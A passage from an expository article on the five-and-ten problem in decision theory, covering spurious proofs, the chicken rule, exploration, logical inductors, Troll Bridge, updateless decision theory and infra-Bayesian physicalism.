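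*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows exactly when a simple agent of this kind fails. For each action, the agent tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order, using a halting oracle to check whether each has a proof, and records the first that does. With two notes, it takes the 5 exactly when the first payoff it tests for taking the 10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tests for taking the 5.

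| First payoff tested for the 5 | First payoff tested for the 10 | Note taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

The agent fails because it knows its own search order. If it could prove that it won't take the 10, it could also prove that taking the 10 pays any amount at all, so it would record whichever amount it tests first. Benson-Tilsen proves that the only strategy that guarantees the best action, whatever the real payoffs are, is to test the highest possible payoff first for every action.

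### Playing chicken

With that search order, an agent that proved it would not take an action would assign that action the highest possible payoff. The chicken rule produces a similar effect directly. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if it can, it takes that action at once. The rule comes from Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which credits the basic idea to both Vladimir Nesov and Slepnev.

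The argument for $P$ depended on the agent's not returning 10. Under the chicken rule, an agent that proved it would not return 10 would then return 10, making the proof wrong. So if the proof system proves only truths, no such proof exists and the rule is never triggered. The agent then compares the real payoffs and takes the 10. In effect, the rule makes the agent satisfy Levi's condition that nobody can deliberate about an option they have already ruled out.

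The rule works by preventing the agent from knowing what it will do, which Benson-Tilsen finds unsatisfactory. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule.

Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013), traces the problem to the comparison between actions. An agent that only looks for a good enough action doesn't need this comparison. It might take any note that it can prove will pay at least 7 dollars. Once it finds such a proof, it takes that note, so the proven statement can't be true merely because the agent did something else. But the designer has to choose the threshold. At 4 dollars the agent might settle for the 5, and at 12 it would find nothing to take. An agent that keeps a fallback option and switches only to something provably better has the original problem again, because it has to prove what the fallback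 would pay even when it doesn't take the fallback.

### When the agent is certain of its choice

An agent that uses probabilities can fail even without Löb's theorem. If it is certain to take the 5, its expected payoff given that it takes the 10 is 0/0, which is undefined. If the program substitutes 0, the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5, as it expected to. Standard Bayesian theory makes such certainty hard to avoid, because it gives every logical truth a probability of one. An agent that knows its source code and inputs should therefore be certain of its choice before it starts to deliberate. A reflective oracle doesn't remove the problem, since it makes self-predictions consistent without selecting the better of two consistent outcomes.

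No agent can be sure that its hardware works, so it can allow for some doubt about which action it will take. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the expectation then has a value, but that the value can be absurd. Suppose the agent thinks it would take the 10 only if a cosmic ray hit its circuits, and that a hit would also cause 30 dollars' worth of damage. Given that it takes the 10, it expects to lose 20 dollars, so it takes the 5. Its belief that only a damaged agent would take the 10 is true because undamaged agents reason this way.

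### Exploration and its costs

The agent can replace such guesses with experience if it sometimes picks an action at random. Suppose it faces the two notes every day and tosses a coin to choose between them on 1 per cent of days. It learns that the 10 pays 10, and randomly taking the 5 costs it an average of 2.5 cents a day.

The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat those days as a special case and keep believing that the 10 would pay nothing on a normal day. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule, similar to the chicken rule, that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

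Exploration is riskier when mistakes are permanent. In the comments on the forum post *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), Garrabrant considers an agent that almost never explores and instead simulates worlds in which its random numbers lead it to explore. It can learn from these simulations without switching itself off in the real world. But this works only if nothing else in the environment responds to what the agent does in the simulations.

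An agent can also learn the wrong thing from exploration, because an unpredictable action may have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. If she steals once at random, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may excuse it as a fluke. If she steals as a matter of policy, she won't get the job. An applicant who learned about stealing from her random thefts would conclude that stealing benefits her.

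The same effect appears in the choice between the two notes if a predictor adds a bonus of 100 dollars times the probability it assigns to the agent taking the 5. An agent that nearly always takes the 5 gets about 105 dollars. On the rare occasions when it explores and takes the 10, the predictor has still assigned a high probability to the 5, so the agent gets about 110. The agent learns to prefer the 10, the predictor learns to predict this, and the agent ends up with little more than 10 dollars. The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied fail in the same way.

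### Logical inductors

A realistic agent can't work out everything that follows from its source code, so it needs probabilities for mathematical statements that it has neither proved nor disproved. A logical inductor, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, gets these probabilities from a simulated market. Programs called traders buy and sell bets on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices must prevent any efficient trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

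This doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem by itself. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and places bets that are cancelled if their condition is false. With these bets, it keeps the market's expected payoff at 5 given that the agent takes the 5, and at 0 given that the agent takes the 10. The agent takes the 5, so the accurate bet stands and the absurd one is cancelled. The trader loses nothing and can repeat this every day indefinitely.

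Other traders could profit by correcting the price only if the agent sometimes took the 10. If the agent explores whenever the probability of an action falls below some small $\varepsilon$, the dominant trader loses money on the days when the agent explores, and its influence shrinks. The agent then learns to take the 10 on all but about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of days, but exploration has its own drawbacks.

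### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a problem for agents with the chicken rule and agents that explore. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge for 10 points or wade through a stream for 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll under the bridge will blow it up and the agent will lose 10 points.

In the probabilistic version, the agent gives probability one to everything provable and follows the chicken rule. The rule makes it cross the bridge if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and stay off if it gives not crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value, and it stays off if the two are equal. If the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, the troll considers that a dumb reason.

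1. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10 points.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent is certain of whatever is provable, so it can't have crossed because crossing looked better than wading.
4. It must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.

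By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing leads to −10. The agent is therefore certain that the bridge would explode, so it wades. Even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, the agent would still refuse to cross, because it never weighs the risk against the 10 points. Yet an agent that crossed because it expected to gain 10 would have been safe.

The agent treats crossing as evidence that its reasoning has failed, much as Joyce's assassin treats shooting as evidence that he has a brain lesion. The chicken rule was meant to stop spurious proofs, but here it supplies the dumb reason for crossing that a new spurious proof relies on.

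Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent explores. The agent can then prove that it would cross only because it was exploring or because of the chicken rule, and the same argument applies. Demski says that a logical inductor that explores might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing. He omits the proof for this case, so this claim is less well supported than the others.

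An ordinary reinforcement learner could also get stuck, since every exploratory crossing would end in an explosion. But if it started out expecting the bridge to be safe, it would cross for that reason and cross safely. The agents that reason about proofs refuse to cross no matter how optimistic they are at the start.

One reader of the post thought that refusing to cross was sane. An agent that acts only on proofs would cross only if it had proved that crossing was safe. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives an earlier version of the problem, in which the better payoff depends on whether PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. A proof-based agent is right to conclude that if it crossed, something would have gone wrong.

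Demski accepts that an agent restricted to proofs may have to stay off the bridge. He objects more strongly when the probabilistic agent stays off, since it could cross as a calculated risk. He compares it to a chess player who sees that sacrificing her queen forces checkmate in four moves. She decides against it because she reasons that only bad players put their queens in danger, and that a bad player would bungle the remaining moves. Demski grants that a history of bad play can justify caution. Her mistake is to treat the sacrifice as a sign of bad play when the only reason to call it bad is the blunders it supposedly predicts.

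Another reader attributed the difference to viewpoint. An observer who sees the agent step onto the bridge can correctly infer that its reasoning has failed, but the agent shouldn't use that inference to decide whether to step onto it. This diagnosis is reasonable, but it doesn't give a rule for separating an action's consequences from what the action would reveal. Demski allows that the problem may be too hard to solve, in which case agents will have to remain vulnerable to it.

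### The choice as a fact about a program

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, represents the choice as the output of a program. The agent has its own source code and a record of everything it has observed, and must choose the program's output. In the version that Benson-Tilsen describes, the agent supposes, for each policy, that its program always follows that policy, then picks the policy with the highest expected utility. It doesn't first update on what it has observed, so it makes the choice its earlier self would have wanted to commit it to. Any copy or accurate prediction of the program changes along with the supposed policy.

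Demski and Garrabrant show the benefit with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability $p$ that it is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she has a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. An updateless Alice therefore keeps even a low card hidden.

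Updateless decision theory requires the agent's earlier self to foresee every situation the agent might face, which an agent smaller than its world can't do. It doesn't remove the five-and-ten problem either, because if the agent already knows that its program won't follow a policy, supposing that it does is as troublesome as supposing that it takes the 10. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time, including when they could change themselves. They sketch basic positive results for several versions of updateless decision theory that maximise expected utility, whereas Löb's theorem had obstructed earlier work on agents that need proofs.

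Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, published in 2021, also treats the choice as a fact about a program. Its hypotheses describe the physical world together with the outputs of programs, and an operation called the bridge transform determines which computations that world is running. The agent evaluates a policy by supposing that its source code produces it wherever the world runs that code, so copies need no special treatment. "Infra-Bayesian" means that beliefs can be sets of probability distributions, which the agent judges by the worst case, so it doesn't have to assign a probability to its own output. Under this theory, the agent can never count the running of an extra computation as bad, so it could not, for example, prefer an empty world to one full of suffering. The 2026 paper on infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning that discusses Newcomb's problem makes more modest use of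 such beliefs, in learning agents that have to be robust to the worst case.

### Who supplies the function

An agent avoids these problems if it receives its payoffs as a function, $f(5) = 5$ and $f(10) = 10$. It evaluates the function at both points and takes the 10. It never reasons about what is true if its own program returns 10, so Löb's theorem does not apply, and it needs no probability for its own choice. ThermodynamicBot avoids self-reference in the same way, by taking its action probabilities from outside.

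Benson-Tilsen notes that in a world where the payoff depends only on the action, the agent could avoid the problem and find the correct payoffs by asking what any program that returned 10 would receive. He keeps the self-referential question because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by reasoning, and an agent that only considers programs in general can't do that.

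Somebody also has to write the function. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the problem looks easy to us because we stand outside it. Once we can imagine putting a different agent into the world, we have already separated the agent from the place it occupies there, which they consider most of the work of writing the function.

Garrabrant gives a case in which it is unclear where to make the cut. An agent and its twin run the same code, and each chooses between 5 and 10 dollars. If they choose differently, both get nothing. He used this case against a proposal that an agent should ignore any proof about its own action and always allow an infinitesimal chance of doing otherwise. Such an agent can still prove things about its twin. If it takes the 5 whenever its proofs about the payoffs conflict, it can use Löb's theorem to prove that its twin will take the 5 and that taking the 10 would therefore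 pay nothing, so both take the 5.

A designer who supplies $f$ to spare the agent this reasoning must decide whether the twin's choice changes with the agent's. If it does, then $f(10) = 10$ and both take the 10. If the designer holds the twin's choice fixed at 5, then $f(10) = 0$, both take the 5, and neither ever sees a result that contradicts $f$.
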